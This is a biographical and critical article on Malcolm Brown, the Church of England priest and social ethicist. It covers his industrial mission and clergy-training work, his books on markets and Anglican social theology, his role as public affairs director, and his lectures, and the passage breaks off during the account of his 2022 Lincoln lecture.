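# Malcolm Brown: Anglican priest, social ethicist and Church of England public affairs director

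## From parish and industrial mission to training clergy

Malcolm Brown is a Church of England priest and a writer on Christian social ethics, the part of theology concerned with what makes a society just. He directed the Church's national work on public policy for 17 years. *UK news in brief* (Church Times, 2024) announced his successor that November, as Brown prepared to retire. Before taking that post, he was a parish priest and workplace chaplain, ran a research foundation in Manchester, and headed a clergy training course in Cambridge. His early research was on ethics and market economics. By the time he spoke at *Being Human* (2021), an online event run by the Christian meditation network WCCM, he had also set up a group within his department to study the ethics of artificial intelligence, robotics and big data.

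For most of his career, Brown faced the problem of explaining why anyone should listen to the Church on subjects such as wages or technology. Economists and engineers know more about markets and machines than priests do, and many people in England hold no Christian belief. Brown met this problem in industrial chaplaincy, wrote a doctorate on one form of it, and then became the Church official responsible for public affairs.

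### An established church and its right to "interfere"

The Church of England is "established", which means the law ties it to the state. The monarch is its Supreme Governor, and 26 of its bishops sit in the House of Lords, where they can speak and vote on legislation. This arrangement applies only in England. Brown stressed its local side in a lecture at Lincoln Cathedral, *Just Church?* (2022), noting that parishes cover the country and that every citizen has a parish church and can call on its clergy. A vicar is therefore also responsible for people who never come to a service.

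For decades, many English clergy took their answer to whether bishops ought to use their position to talk about housing or unemployment from William Temple (1881–1944). He was Archbishop of York from 1929 and of Canterbury from 1942, according to the biographical note *William Temple* on the T. S. Eliot website. In 1942 Penguin published his *Christianity and Social Order*, a small paperback that sold tens of thousands of copies. Its first chapter is titled "What Right has the Church to Interfere?"

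Temple gave four grounds. First, bad housing and unemployment cause suffering, which Christians cannot ignore. Second, the economic system forms the character of the people who live under it, so a church that cares about character has to care about the system. Third, the existing order could be challenged as unjust. Finally, Temple believed in a natural order in which God intends a purpose for each human activity, and thought that people could judge an economy against it. Production, for example, exists so that people can consume what they need, so an economy that treats production or profit as an end in itself has the wrong priorities.

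Temple limited this broad licence to speak by keeping his main text to principles and putting his practical proposals in an appendix. Brown explains the reason using the example of income tax. A finance minister can do nothing with a bishop's statement that we should all love one another more, but a bishop who announces the correct rate of income tax claims God's authority for a number that theology cannot supply. A statement such as "those who can spare more should pay a larger share" would fall between the two. It would rule out some budgets but leave the rates to people who understand public finance. Theologians call a guideline at that level a "middle axiom". Temple never used the term, Brown notes, but the approach informed the Church's work on social questions for several decades.

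It depended on outside knowledge. Temple consulted the economist John Maynard Keynes on economic policy and brought specialists together at gatherings such as the Malvern Conference of 1941, where theology was one discipline among several. It also depended on people sharing enough moral ground for a Christian principle to make sense to non-Christians. Brown's first book on economics is largely about what happens when people lack that shared ground.

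### Kent, Southampton and industrial mission

Brown started out in Kent and Southampton, where he served in parishes and worked as an industrial missioner, according to Church House Publishing's author profile, *Malcolm Brown*, which gives no dates for this period. Parish work involves services, funerals, visits and local meetings. Industrial mission was more unusual, and most of it has since disappeared.

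*Industrial Mission*, Brady's history of the movement and its influence, starts in Sheffield in 1944. Leslie Hunter, the city's bishop, was troubled that many people in his heavily industrial diocese had little or no contact with the Church, and he asked a priest named Ted Wickham to try something new. Wickham went into the factories and talked to people there. He thought the parish system was partly at fault, because a church organised entirely by territory could not reach a society organised around work. A steelworker might live in one parish but spend most of the day in a plant that no vicar ever entered.

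Other English cities copied the Sheffield model, as did churches as far away as South Korea. The publisher's description of *Engaging Mission* (2011), by Peter Cope and Mike West, who both had long careers in industrial mission, calls the movement the churches' largest single outreach programme in the second half of the twentieth century. Chaplains discussed whatever mattered to the workers. This approach rested on the belief that God is already active in the world and that people may experience this without religious vocabulary. Brady adds that because the chaplains were not trying to recruit churchgoers, organisations that might have distrusted a church's motives were willing to work with them.

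Southampton had one of the stronger teams. Its chaplaincy, later named IBEX, for the churches working in industry, business and the economy, kept up good relations with employers and local politicians. One of its Methodist missioners formed links with the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions. Brady does not place Brown in any of this, so it is evidence of the setting rather than of what he did there. Brady quotes the researcher Helen Cameron, who distinguished industrial mission both from listening alongside poor communities and from running projects for them. In Cameron's account, industrial missioners immersed themselves in the moral questions of working life, and sometimes in its politics. This setting helps to explain Brown's later interests, because a priest who did such work would eventually have to form a view about markets.

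### The William Temple Foundation

Brown then spent ten years in Manchester as Executive Secretary of the William Temple Foundation, roughly during the 1990s, since his next post began in 2000. The Foundation had begun as a college in memory of Temple, first in North Wales and then in Rugby, where lay men and women learned to relate Christian faith to secular life. According to its *Our History*, it moved to the Manchester Business School in 1971 and became a "college without walls" that ran training programmes, did research, published and taught Christian social ethics. It also brought theologians, economists and activists together through church networks across Europe.

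John Atherton, whom the William Temple Foundation remembers as one of Britain's leading theologians of economic life, was behind much of that European work. He also supervised Brown's doctorate at Manchester University. The Foundation does not mention Brown in its history or describe the Executive Secretary's duties, so his publications show his part in its programme more clearly. He co-edited *Putting Theology to Work*, a collection of theological essays on unemployment and the future of work. It followed *Unemployment and the Future of Work*, a 1997 church report whose influence Brady wonders whether the British churches have matched since. Paul Ballard, who was Brown's co-author eight years later, reviewed the collection in the journal *Theology* (*Book Review*, 1998).

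### Training clergy in Cambridge

From 2000 to 2007 Brown was principal of the East Anglian Ministerial Training Course, which prepared people for ordination in the east of England. In 2005 it became the Eastern Region Ministry Course (ERMC), the name most notes on his career use. In its own history, ERMC traces the course to 1979 and to founders who wanted a "theological college without walls", much the same phrase the Foundation had used in Manchester. The course trained Methodist and United Reformed candidates alongside Anglicans and belonged to the Cambridge Theological Federation, a group of colleges from several denominations that share teaching.

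Students on such a course train without living at a college full-time. Most now study part-time for three years, with weekly evening classes, residential weekends, a summer school and practical work in local churches, according to ERMC's *Prepare for ministry*.

Reorganisation must have taken up much of the principal's time. The Hind Report of 2003, a Church of England report on theological education, led to larger training regions, so in 2005 the East Anglian course merged with part of the St Albans and Oxford Ministry Course and took on the diocese of St Albans. The next year the United Reformed Church withdrew from regional training courses after changing its policy, and the course's office moved across Cambridge to Wesley House.

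Brown taught throughout this period. According to the author's note in his textbook, *Tensions in Christian Ethics* (2010), he taught ethics for the Federation's master's degree in pastoral theology, which ran under Anglia Ruskin University, and undergraduate ethics for the Federation and the University of Wales, Bangor. The note lists his main research interests as the dialogue between economics and Christian ethics, the importance of "place" in practical theology, and the new ground rules needed for public theology. He published both his books on economics while he held the post.

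### *After the Market*

*After the Market: Economics, Moral Agreement and the Churches' Mission* (2004) grew out of Brown's Manchester doctorate. According to the publisher's summary, Brown asks how the churches can say anything useful about a market economy that dominates everyone's life (Peter Lang, 2004). In his review, Oslington (2005) recounts from Brown's preface that Brown had worked in industrial mission and in church bodies concerned with the economy, had come up against the case for markets, and had struggled with it.

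The case for markets that held his attention rests on moral disagreement and has little to do with making people rich. The argument is that people have conflicting ideas of what is right, and no reasoning will get them all to agree. Because they cannot agree on what a fair distribution of wealth would be, a government that enforces one imposes some people's morality on the rest. In a market, buyer and seller need to agree only on a price, so people with incompatible convictions can deal with one another in freedom and peace.

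Brown thought most Christian criticism failed to address this argument. A preacher who complains that markets have no morals is describing something their defenders consider a merit.

He also found little help in the theology available to him. Liberal theologians start from the individual and individual freedom, as defenders of markets do, and Peter Lang calls the resulting critique "muted or incoherent". Communitarian theologians, who were dominant when Brown was writing, start from the community and tradition that form a person. They took little interest in economics and had no ready answer to the problem of disagreement that markets are supposed to solve.

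To get past this, Brown turned to Alasdair MacIntyre, the Scottish philosopher who wrote *After Virtue*. MacIntyre attacks liberalism but rejects the communitarian label. Brown took from him the idea of an "epistemological crisis", the point at which a tradition's own resources no longer solve its problems, and applied it to the church bodies that commented on the economy. He then worked through many contemporary theologians, from Michael Novak, an American defender of capitalism, to John Milbank, an English critic of secular reason, and collected elements for his own position.

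Brown called his approach "dialogic traditionalism". It takes from liberalism the insistence on talking across boundaries, and from communitarianism the commitment to exploring one's own identity. Christians enter the conversation as Christians, because their faith gives them a reason to talk, and they look for what Brown calls "limited substantive agreement about ends". On low pay, for example, a chaplain would argue openly from Christian belief and look for particular points that an employer or a trade unionist could accept for their own reasons. Temple could begin from principles that he expected most people to recognise, whereas Brown thinks people have to look for agreement and will probably find only a little. He also discusses at length what this would mean for industrial mission and for the Board for Social Responsibility, the Church's national body for social questions.

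Oslington, an economist at the University of New South Wales, gave the book a mixed review in the *Journal of Markets & Morality*. He thought Brown's diagnosis of the church bodies was largely correct, and he praised the book's history of their work and its attention to practice. He even called it a "delusion" that people still agree enough about values to derive middle axioms. But he found the chapter on economists "quick and unsympathetic". He also wanted a longer historical view, arguing that the Church's social bodies have trouble with markets because they descend from a nineteenth-century reaction against political economy.

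Oslington's doubts about Brown's use of MacIntyre are well aimed. Brown looks for fragments of agreement, whereas MacIntyre wants large, coherent accounts of what human life is for, and *After Virtue* presents the fragmentation of modern morality as the problem. Brown could reply that one can accept MacIntyre's account of the problem without accepting his solution. Oslington's other main objection, that the doctrine in this "traditionalism" is thin and vague, is harder to answer. The model relies on Christians contributing something definite. If they contribute little more than goodwill, the conversation loses what was supposed to distinguish it from ordinary liberal discussion. Oslington judged the model a modest update of the British tradition of social theology, and suspected that the subject needed altogether different structures.

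### *The Church and Economic Life*

Brown's other book on the economy, written with Ballard, is *The Church and Economic Life: A Documentary Study, 1945 to the Present* (Epworth, 2006). It covers how the British churches responded to changes in industry and the economy after the Second World War. Over 468 pages, Brown and Ballard reprinted texts that were otherwise hard to find and added short commentaries to put each in context, so the collection also serves as a critical history.

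The documentary study has a plainer thesis than *After the Market*. Its thesis is that concern for the economy is a vital part of Christian reflection and action, and that people have misunderstood and underplayed it. Brown had already devoted a chapter of *After the Market* to the history of these organisations, which Oslington, reading from Australia, found especially helpful. The documentary study lets readers check that history against the sources. It has since become more useful because, by Brady's account, most of England's industrial missions had closed by 2024.

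## Director of Mission and Public Affairs, later Faith and Public Life

Brown left the Cambridge course in 2007 and became the Church of England's Director of Mission and Public Affairs. The exact month is uncertain, but in November 2024 Church Times described him as retiring after 17 years, which fits a start in 2007. The journalist Paul Rodgers's *Darwin in Sunday School* (September 2008) and the Anglican Communion News Service's *New secretary for inter religious affairs for Church of England* (2011) both call him director. SPCK's web page for his May 2010 textbook is out of date in calling him principal in Cambridge.

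### Whom the director serves

The Archbishops' Council, the Church's national executive body, employs the director, who reports to its Secretary General. According to *About the role*, the Church of England's advertisement for the post after the death of Brown's successor, the department directly supports the Archbishops of Canterbury and York and the 26 bishops in the House of Lords. The General Synod, the Church's elected assembly, approves the Council's budget, and Synod members can question the Council and its committees, but the Synod does not run the Council.

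The old title, Mission and Public Affairs, covered both a department of paid staff, which Brown ran, and the Mission and Public Affairs Council, a committee of the Archbishops' Council. The committee's chair answered the Synod's questions. The Church of England's *Questions of which notice has been given under Standing Orders 112–116* (2022) lists questions members asked the committee at a single meeting in February 2022, on topics including chaplains to Gypsy, Traveller and Roma communities, the number of "eco churches", abortion pills taken at home and a government consultation on conversion therapy.

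Much of the department's work appeared under other people's names. According to the Church of England job notice *Parliamentary and Policy Researcher*, its parliamentary staff research and draft speeches and questions for the bishops. Other staff answered government consultations and wrote papers for Synod debates. In June 2019 the committee and the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, published research on the two-child limit in welfare benefits. From 2020 the department also managed a £16 million Church of England fund for investments with a social purpose. When Brown appointed a new home affairs adviser, he told Christian Today, in *New home affairs adviser for Church of England*, that he was building "a small team of skilled and experienced staff" whose specialisms complemented one another.

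A statement from the department carries less authority than a vote of the Synod. In December 2006, shortly before Brown arrived, the government published plans to renew Trident, Britain's submarine-based nuclear weapons. The Mission and Public Affairs Council made a submission, but a Church of England agenda paper still proposed a Synod debate so that the Church could offer "a considered view" before the consultation closed. Bishops in the Lords have a different kind of authority because they can question ministers. The director has no vote in the Lords and no electorate. He can explain the Church's position and apply it to current events, but he cannot decide what it is.

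### An apology to Darwin

In September 2008 Brown contributed a short essay, "Good Religion Needs Good Science", to a new section of the Church of England's website. The section marked two anniversaries falling in 2009, the bicentenary of Charles Darwin's birth and 150 years since *On the Origin of Species*. Near the end of the essay Brown addressed Darwin, writing that "the Church of England owes you an apology for misunderstanding you".

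Christian Today's *Time to 'think again' on Darwin, says Church of England* quotes the essay at length. Brown began by observing that people tend to panic when a big new idea seems to threaten every old certainty. The Church had made that mistake with Galileo, he wrote, and "some church people" repeated it with Darwin in the 1860s. Darwin had observed the world, framed a theory and patiently looked for evidence that might support or contradict it. Brown saw no conflict between this method and Christian teaching, and noted that Jesus also asked people to reason from what they saw around them.

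He then criticised some of Darwin's admirers for treating natural selection as a theory of everything because it had worked so well in biology and was so easy to grasp in outline. Brown called this dangerous as well as wrong, because people had used it to justify racism and other discrimination. He said Christians would want to stress the human capacity for love and self-sacrifice, which he thought compatible in principle with Darwin's theory.

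Newspapers had the story before the web pages were live, and several reported it as the Church's own apology. Darwin's descendants disagreed about it, according to *Apologies to Darwin?* from the American National Center for Science Education. Andrew Darwin, a great-great-grandson, asked why anyone would bother, saying that an apology after 200 years mainly makes the person apologising feel better. Horace Barlow, a great-grandson, thought Darwin would have been pleased. At the Vatican, Archbishop Gianfranco Ravasi said that perhaps people should stop issuing apologies "as if history was a court eternally in session". The Southern Baptist leader Albert Mohler attacked Brown for suggesting an apology, according to GFM Archives.

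Rodgers had the best objection, that none of this was news. The Church had come to terms with Darwin long before, and had allowed his burial in Westminster Abbey in 1882. The essay is also inconsistent about who was at fault, since it blames "some church people" but apologises on behalf of the whole Church. Officials told the Associated Press that Brown's statement reflected the Church's position on Darwin but was not an official apology. Brown kept his job, but the same week Michael Reiss, a priest and biologist, resigned as the Royal Society's director of education after an outcry over his view that science teachers should discuss creationism when pupils raise it.

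Brown described a professor in Kansas whose students from fundamentalist families were creationists at home and Darwinists at college, and said that nobody could live like that with integrity. In a comment on Thinking Anglicans' *Evolution and the Church of England*, Martin Reynolds replied that gay Christians had been saying the same for decades about the Church's attitude to them.

### Secretary to the Pilling group

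Brown spent about two years on the subject as secretary to the House of Bishops Working Group on Human Sexuality. Sir Joseph Pilling, a retired civil servant, chaired the group, which reported at the end of 2013. Brown wrote briefing papers, did research and helped to draft the report, but was not a member of the group. In February 2014 he explained the result to a diocesan synod, the assembly of a diocese. In *Pilling Report*, Brown (2014) said he used to teach Christian ethics through the market economy because that let him avoid homosexuality, "and then it comes round and bites you".

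The group proposed no change in the Church's teaching. It recommended allowing clergy and parish councils who felt called to do so to recognise a faithful same-sex relationship publicly. It avoided the word "blessing" because what the Church blesses is close to what it teaches, though Brown said the press had lost that distinction within ten minutes. He defended the idea as a "pastoral accommodation", in which the Church responds to people's actual circumstances and perhaps adapts its doctrine later. Keith Sinclair, the Bishop of Birkenhead, disagreed and wrote a minority statement, which the group included in the report.

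Critics complained that the report was thin on Scripture, theology and science. Brown replied that more of any of them would not have helped. Sinclair and another priest, David Runcorn, had each written an appendix on the Bible, and prayerful study had led them to different conclusions. The scientists did not settle the matter either. Brown said that each arrived with a briefcase of research papers and no two had brought the same ones. He admitted that for about 18 months he had believed ethicists could solve the problem.

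Brown had studied this kind of disagreement in *After the Market*, and his answer here was similar. He put most weight on the report's call for "facilitated conversations", in which opponents would listen for what was authentically Christian in each other and would not walk out when offended. But many conservatives thought Scripture had already settled the question. To them, an invitation to keep talking conceded the main point in advance. Brown's reply was fair. The group had tried argument for over a year and had mostly heard prepared speeches from both sides. But this shows only that the argument had stalled, and one side could still have been right.

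While explaining one recommendation, he said "we", then told the synod that he shouldn't, since he had only worked for the group. He also warned his audience not to treat the report as permission to begin anything, because that decision belonged to the bishops and the wider Church.

### Marriage registers

Most of the job was less dramatic. In 2019 Parliament passed an Act that allowed mothers' names to appear in marriage records in England and Wales. The government planned to do this by closing churches' register books. The couple would instead sign a "marriage document" at the wedding, which had to reach the local register office within seven days. Premier Christian News reported that the couple would be legally responsible for its delivery. The Home Office expected to save more than £30 million.

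In early August the Faculty Office, which handles marriage law for the Archbishop of Canterbury, warned that the change might come by the end of the year, leaving only months to train more than 20,000 clergy. Many had heard nothing about it. Church Times (2019) reported that the Bishop of Truro was among those who complained online. On 9 August Brown tried to reassure them in a comment, saying that the Church was in close discussions with the General Register Office and was "absolutely committed to making the new system work" within a church wedding.

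Alongside Brown's comment, Premier Christian News printed a larger worry from a member of the General Synod, who argued that if the Church loses its legal duties one at a time, the state will eventually say that the Church does nothing for it and cut its tie to the Church. A promise of a smooth handover does not answer that argument, but Brown's own account of establishment could, because it starts from the parish and every citizen's claim on its clergy. On that account, the important part of a vicar's role is to marry anyone in the parish, which the vicar can still do whoever files the paperwork.

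### A new title and the Bloom Review

Brown was still Director of Mission and Public Affairs in October 2022, but by 26 April 2023 he was Director of Faith and Public Life. The change accompanied a reorganisation, which the trustees describe in the Archbishops' Council's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 31 December 2023* (2023) as bringing together work on policy and government, relations with other faiths, and externally funded social projects. They list it among their measures against damage to the Church's reputation from "contentious and divisive issues". The committee kept its old name and was still called the Mission and Public Affairs Council in 2026.

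The earliest dated use of the new title comes from his response to the Bloom Review, a report to the government on how it deals with faith groups. The Church of England (2023) text is unsigned, but Fulcrum's *Bloom Review* (2023), a notice on an Anglican website, attributes it to Brown. He began by saying that churches and other faith groups were at the centre of community life. He wrote that the Church alone took part in more than 35,000 community initiatives and that most people in England and Wales identified with a religion, so faith was "not a minority pursuit". He welcomed the review's call for better religious literacy, meaning a working knowledge of the main faiths, and asked for religious communities to be involved in any training.

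Brown's more interesting claim was that "everyone has a belief-system which guides their lives". If so, an official who treats believers as a special group overlooks his own beliefs. The claim fits Brown's case in *After the Market* for arguing openly as a Christian. But a humanist could accept the claim and still ask why only one belief system gets 26 seats in Parliament. That July the All-Party Parliamentary Humanist Group organised a Commons debate on those seats, though not in reply to Brown.

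The bishops could take the same concern further than Brown, who could only say that he looked forward to hearing more. The Church of England Parliamentary Unit's *Bishop of Lichfield asks about faith literacy in public institutions* (2024) records that in May 2024 the bishop asked the government what it was doing to improve "faith literacy" among civil servants, police, health workers and prison staff, and received a written answer.

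### Retirement and successors

Brown retired between 8 November 2024, when Church Times named his successor, and early 2025, when the paper expected the new director to start. Neither the paper nor the Church gave an exact date, and retirement is the only recorded reason for his departure.

His successor, Richard Sudworth, was a priest who had worked in a largely Muslim part of Birmingham and then advised the Archbishop of Canterbury on relations with other faiths. In a statement from the Archbishop of Canterbury (2018), Brown welcomed him to the advisory post as one of the Church's "leading practitioners in inter faith matters". According to the Church Times' *Obituary* (2026), Sudworth argued as director that public engagement was central to the Church's mission and should not be a sideline for a few bishops in the Lords. He died of cancer on 15 December 2025, aged 57, within a year of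 taking over.

Richard Chapman, the Church's Head of Parliamentary Affairs, filled in as interim director. In 2026 the Church appointed Linsay Cunningham, to start that September, as Lewis reported in *CofE appoints NHS strategist as new Director of Faith and Public Life*. Cunningham came from an NHS hospital group and had earlier been a researcher in the House of Commons and a council cabinet member. The advertisement had required the director to be a Christian, but not necessarily a priest. It also stated that planned legislation would replace the Archbishops' Council with a new body, Church of England National Services, and that the director would have to lead the team through the move.

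## Christian ethics and Anglican social theology in his books and lectures

As director, Brown explained positions the Church had already taken, but he could argue for his own in his books and lectures. He published a textbook in 2010, edited a volume on the Church's social thought in 2014, and lectured at Blackburn Cathedral in 2018 and Lincoln in 2022. He kept returning to the problem he had raised in *After the Market*, that people in the same country no longer share an account of what is good. In the textbook he mostly explained the problem to students. By 2022 he was offering the Church of England's own untidy history as part of the answer.

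### *Tensions in Christian Ethics*

The textbook grew out of Brown's teaching in Cambridge. He began with meta-ethics, which asks what words like "good" and "ought" mean and what, if anything, grounds them. His publisher's summary ties these questions to "the state we're in". It does not settle whether that state is postmodernity, in which no single account of reason or progress is generally accepted, or a new phase of modernity.

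In his opening chapter, Brown dates the change to 1979, when Ayatollah Khomeini came to power in Iran and Margaret Thatcher won her first election in Britain. Khomeini made the Western public aware of militant Islam. Thatcher's victory marked the end of the post-war consensus and let markets into more and more of social life. Brown admits that the shared date is mainly "a convenient hook", but he thinks the two events stand for a worldwide change in who people mean by "we". When Thatcher's supporters asked of a colleague, "Is he one of us?", they did not mean "us" to include the whole nation. This change weakens moral language, because a speaker who says "we ought to look after the old" has to know who "we" are.

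Brown's worked example is the 2008 American presidential election, which was under way as he drafted the chapter. Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president, stood for close, religious communities wary of outsiders, while Barack Obama stood for a mixed nation with duties to the rest of the world. Brown saw in the contest an old question about whether people learn what is good inside a particular community, religion and nation, or have to look beyond these so that people from very different traditions can discuss justice and understand each other. He then pointed out that both camps supported market economics, which in its pure form treats community, culture and religion as irrelevant. On that account, Palin's admirers supported an economic theory that disregarded the small-town life they were defending.

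He set ideals against pragmatics in the same way, arguing that an ideal nobody can put into practice is little use, but that an ethicist who considers only what is practicable ends up with mere expediency. He also asked whether theology has anything to offer public life or is mainly about how Christians behave. He wrote that when the British assumed they were Christian by default, Christian ethics shrank to "sanctified common sense" and people stopped noticing how strange and demanding the Bible can be. That assumption no longer holds, so Christians have to explain what they believe about Christ and salvation before they can say what they want from society. Earlier clergy, by contrast, were often taught ethics as an appendage to pastoral care.

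Brown had already argued with the theologian Ronald Preston about how far people can reason their way to agreement. Preston told Brown that he took MacIntyre too seriously, and believed that a common rationality would eventually bring people with different outlooks to shared positions. In *'You Take Alasdair Macintyre Much too Seriously' (Ronald Preston)*, Brown (2004) replied by asking whether either man had taken the global economy seriously enough.

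The published praise for the textbook comes from endorsements that the publisher used to sell it, so they reveal little about its faults. Stephen Pattison of Birmingham University commended Brown for "sharp and stimulating discussions" of just war, human rights, the market and sexuality. Ian Markham of Virginia Theological Seminary called him "fair, thoughtful and judicious".

### A name that echoes Rome

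*Anglican Social Theology* (2014) originated after the financial crisis of 2008, when a group of bishops in hard-hit dioceses wanted stronger theological foundations for their churches' social projects. Brown edited the volume and wrote its first and last chapters. The other contributors included Alan Suggate, the leading authority on Temple, and Jonathan Chaplin, who wrote on the evangelicals. Anna Rowlands compared Anglican thought with Catholic Social Teaching, the Roman Catholic Church's official teaching on society, work and the economy. John Hughes, a young Cambridge priest, covered the theologians who came after Temple. He died in a car accident in June 2014, shortly before the book was published.

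In *Anglican Social Theology*, Brown begins his case for the project with a pattern he had seen in one recession after another. Churches respond to hardship with energy and kindness. Critics then tell them that their job is to save souls, and volunteers tire because the poverty does not go away. Brown says the Church has never been especially good at giving the theological answer that both groups need, so the work fades until the next downturn.

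Brown thinks the Church's need to justify its social role is fairly modern. In a small, settled community, people took it for granted that the Church looked after the poor. When the state took on welfare and religion came to seem a private matter, the Church had to explain, "not least to itself", why the welfare of a whole community was its business. Anglican activists envied their Catholic colleagues, who could point to an established body of teaching. Brown chose the name "Anglican social theology" to echo Catholic social teaching.

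Brown argues cautiously that a distinctively Anglican tradition of social engagement runs through the twentieth century and into the twenty-first, though it sometimes disappears from view, and that it is strong enough to be useful now. He does not promise a handbook or a school of thought with clear borders, which makes the comparison with Catholic teaching awkward. A Catholic who runs a food bank can cite a teaching that carries her church's authority, while Brown's contributors offer an Anglican several theological reasons, some of which conflict. That may well be an honest picture of the Church of England, but it is less useful to a volunteer facing a hostile question.

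Two sympathetic reviewers questioned how accessible *Anglican Social Theology* was. Paul Bayes, the Bishop of Liverpool, said he badly needed the book but could not pretend to understand all of it. He called it a toolbox for making the resource that ordinary Christians needed, not the resource itself. Edward Carter, reviewing it four years after it came out, could not work out who would read it. He thought it too dense for someone setting up a food bank and too full of jargon for most politicians. Peter Sedgwick (2018) was more positive. In his Church Times review of a later collection, *Theology Reforming Society*, edited by Stephen Spencer, he wrote that the House of Bishops had wanted a teaching document and that Brown's book "did its job very well".

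### What Brown keeps and changes in Temple

Brown kept much of Temple's method. He still wanted the Church to start from theological principles, leave the details of policy to others, and listen to people who know the subject. At Lincoln he called this "evidence-based ethics". But he thought three things Temple relied on had gone. Temple could take the Church's national standing for granted, but by Brown's time its membership was ageing and shrinking. Temple also wrote for a country united by the war, and could expect other experts to treat theology as an equal partner.

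Brown holds theologians partly responsible for this last loss. As the century went on, they became timid alongside increasingly confident economists and scientists. Church reports came to consist mostly of other people's views, followed by a rather apologetic theological appendix.

Brown now finds even the most famous report of the period, *Faith in the City*, "rather limp". A commission set up by Archbishop Robert Runcie published this report on the state of the inner cities in 1985, after riots in Brixton, Toxteth and elsewhere. Ministers attacked it as Marxist, which greatly increased its sales. In Brown's view, the commissioners seemed to think that ministers did not know what their policies were doing to poor areas, and they hardly considered that Thatcherism might be a moral programme as well as an economic one. He had made the same complaint about preachers who told the defenders of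 markets that markets have no morals.

John Atherton, Brown's former doctoral supervisor, was one of the book's sharpest critics. In *A Reflection on 'Anglican Social Theology'* (2014), published by the William Temple Foundation, he objected to the attention it gave to "post-liberal" theologians, chiefly John Milbank and the American Stanley Hauerwas. As Atherton read them, they wanted a distinctively Christian theology that stands apart from economics and the other secular disciplines Temple had depended on. Hughes presented Rowan Williams, the former Archbishop of Canterbury, and to some extent Brown, as holding the two approaches together. To Atherton this felt like forcing together things that may be irreconcilable. The title of his full response, which the Foundation posted under *John Atherton reflects on 'Anglican Social Theology'* (2014), begins "More Religious than Social. More Churchy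 than Worldly."

Atherton had identified a real conflict over whether an economist's findings can correct what a theologian says about wages. In his own writing, Brown sides with Temple, since he still wants the economist in the discussion and asks only that the theologian speak up. He supported this position with Atherton's own history, which described an age of "atonement", when the Church tried to draw people out of a wicked world, and a later age of "incarnation", when it looked for God already at work there. Brown thought that a church which held to one doctrine and dropped the other would get its theology badly wrong. Atherton's point is therefore a stronger objection to Hughes's chapter than to Brown's.

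Chris Baker, the Foundation's director of research, made a different complaint in *William Temple And The 2015 Election* (2015). He said the contributors spent so much time explaining how the Church had moved beyond Temple that they exposed the lack of a viable alternative. This is unfair to Brown, whose thesis is about continuity, but Brown does list the conditions that Temple's method needed and say they have gone, and he is much vaguer about what should replace it. The nearest thing to an example is Archbishop Justin Welby's challenge to the payday lender Wonga, which Brown, according to Carter, welcomed as a fresh way for the Church to speak. Welby had said the Church would help credit unions to compete Wonga out of business, which is quite unlike a middle axiom because the Church was offering to do something itself.

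### Blackburn: a defence of vagueness

The 2014 book was a response to an economic crisis, but within two years the arguments in Britain were about nationhood. Carter pointed out that the book came before the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump. Brown had partly anticipated this change. In his conclusion he worried that "today's culture demands much greater clarity about identity and boundaries" than the Church of England could easily supply, but he largely set the worry aside.

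Brown returned to the subject in a chapter for a collection that grew out of a conference on Anglican social theology, held in January 2017 at Mirfield, a monastic community in Yorkshire. In *Theology Reforming Society*, a review of the collection, Carter reports two developments in the chapter. Brown now thought the most pressing task was to find a secure place for evangelicals within or alongside the tradition. He also called Anglicanism a "contested tradition" and suggested that this fitted it to speak to a society full of conflict.

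Brown built his Blackburn lecture of 21 February 2018 around that second idea. In *Social Theology After William Temple*, the abridged version on the Foundation's website, he recalls that Temple used "welfare state" to explain why a state should exist at all, which is for the good of its citizens. Temple contrasted it with a "power state", whose citizens exist to serve its might. Brown feared that the welfare state might die because nobody believed in that purpose any longer, and that cuts were not the main threat to it.

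No party seemed to Brown to be thinking deeply about this. The bishops' letter for the 2015 election had rejected both a minimal state and nostalgia for 1945, and had called for a politics built around community. Brown saw the influence of two movements in the letter, Red Tory and Blue Labour. Red Tories are conservatives who distrust unrestrained markets, and Blue Labour is a strand of the Labour Party that puts family, faith and place ahead of central planning. Both draw on Christian ideas, and he thought they were probably the closest social theology had come to shaping political ideology since Temple, though neither had won over its party. Theresa May, whom *The Guardian* had taken for an instinctive Red Tory, was leading a party that had become an unstable coalition.

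Brown said that Anglicans ought to understand coalitions. Their Church contains Catholic, evangelical and liberal parties, each convinced that its own project is the only legitimate one, and he thought the Church of England would die if any of them drove out the others. He argued that each party needs correction from the others, just as Christians need the Jesus of John's Gospel to fill out the Jesus of Luke's, and the letter of James to correct the letters of Paul. He saw the "wishy-washiness" that embarrasses Anglicans as a set of skills for living with people who disagree.

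The comparison with the Bible is clever, but it does not quite prove Brown's point. The early Church accepted four Gospels and rejected others. A conservative could agree that Luke is incomplete without John and still deny that every party in the modern Church has a similar claim to be heard. Brown says the coalition must be broad, but he does not say how to tell when a view falls outside it.

Carter also made a practical objection in his review, that the Church's "weak and cautious public voice" during the referendum had undercut the optimism of the 2014 book. A sceptic would say that Anglican moderation usually turns out this way. In *Society needs us to be Anglican, not sectarian*, the Church Times version of the lecture, Brown (2018) found both campaigns shallow but called the vote "a reassertion of the importance of culture, community, and identity". He thought Christians had something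 to say about these matters.

At Lincoln in 2022, Brown gave a fuller account of the Church's silence. Research by the Church, including confidential conversations, had identified the votes of only a dozen of well over a hundred bishops, and he thought two of those had chosen Leave. Around ninety preferred not to say, because opinion in their dioceses had split between city and countryside or between suburb and inner city. They saw no strong reason to align the Church with one side. This is a reasonable defence of not telling people how to vote, but Carter's complaint was broader. Carter had also wanted a serious theology of place at a time of mass migration, which a bishop could have supplied without mentioning the vote.

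### Lincoln: Catholic teaching and the parish

Brown gave "Just Church?" in October 2022, shortly after Queen Elizabeth II died and the government abandoned most of a disastrous "mini-budget". The Chancellor's refusal to publish the independent assessment of his figures bothered Brown more than the tax cuts did, because a precedent for escaping scrutiny is much harder to reverse than a tax cut. He saw this as a quiet, English example of how, in many countries, the ways people had found to settle their differences without violence were failing.

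Earlier speakers in the series had discussed Catholic Social Teaching in depth. Brown said he was no expert on it and recommended Rowlands's recent book. He also called the two bodies of thought "fraternal traditions", a phrase Rowlands had chosen partly as a joke about how few women had worked in either. The Church of England calls itself both Catholic and Reformed, so Brown regarded the main Catholic concepts as part of its own inheritance. He named the common good, the idea that a society should aim at the flourishing of all its members together, and subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves.

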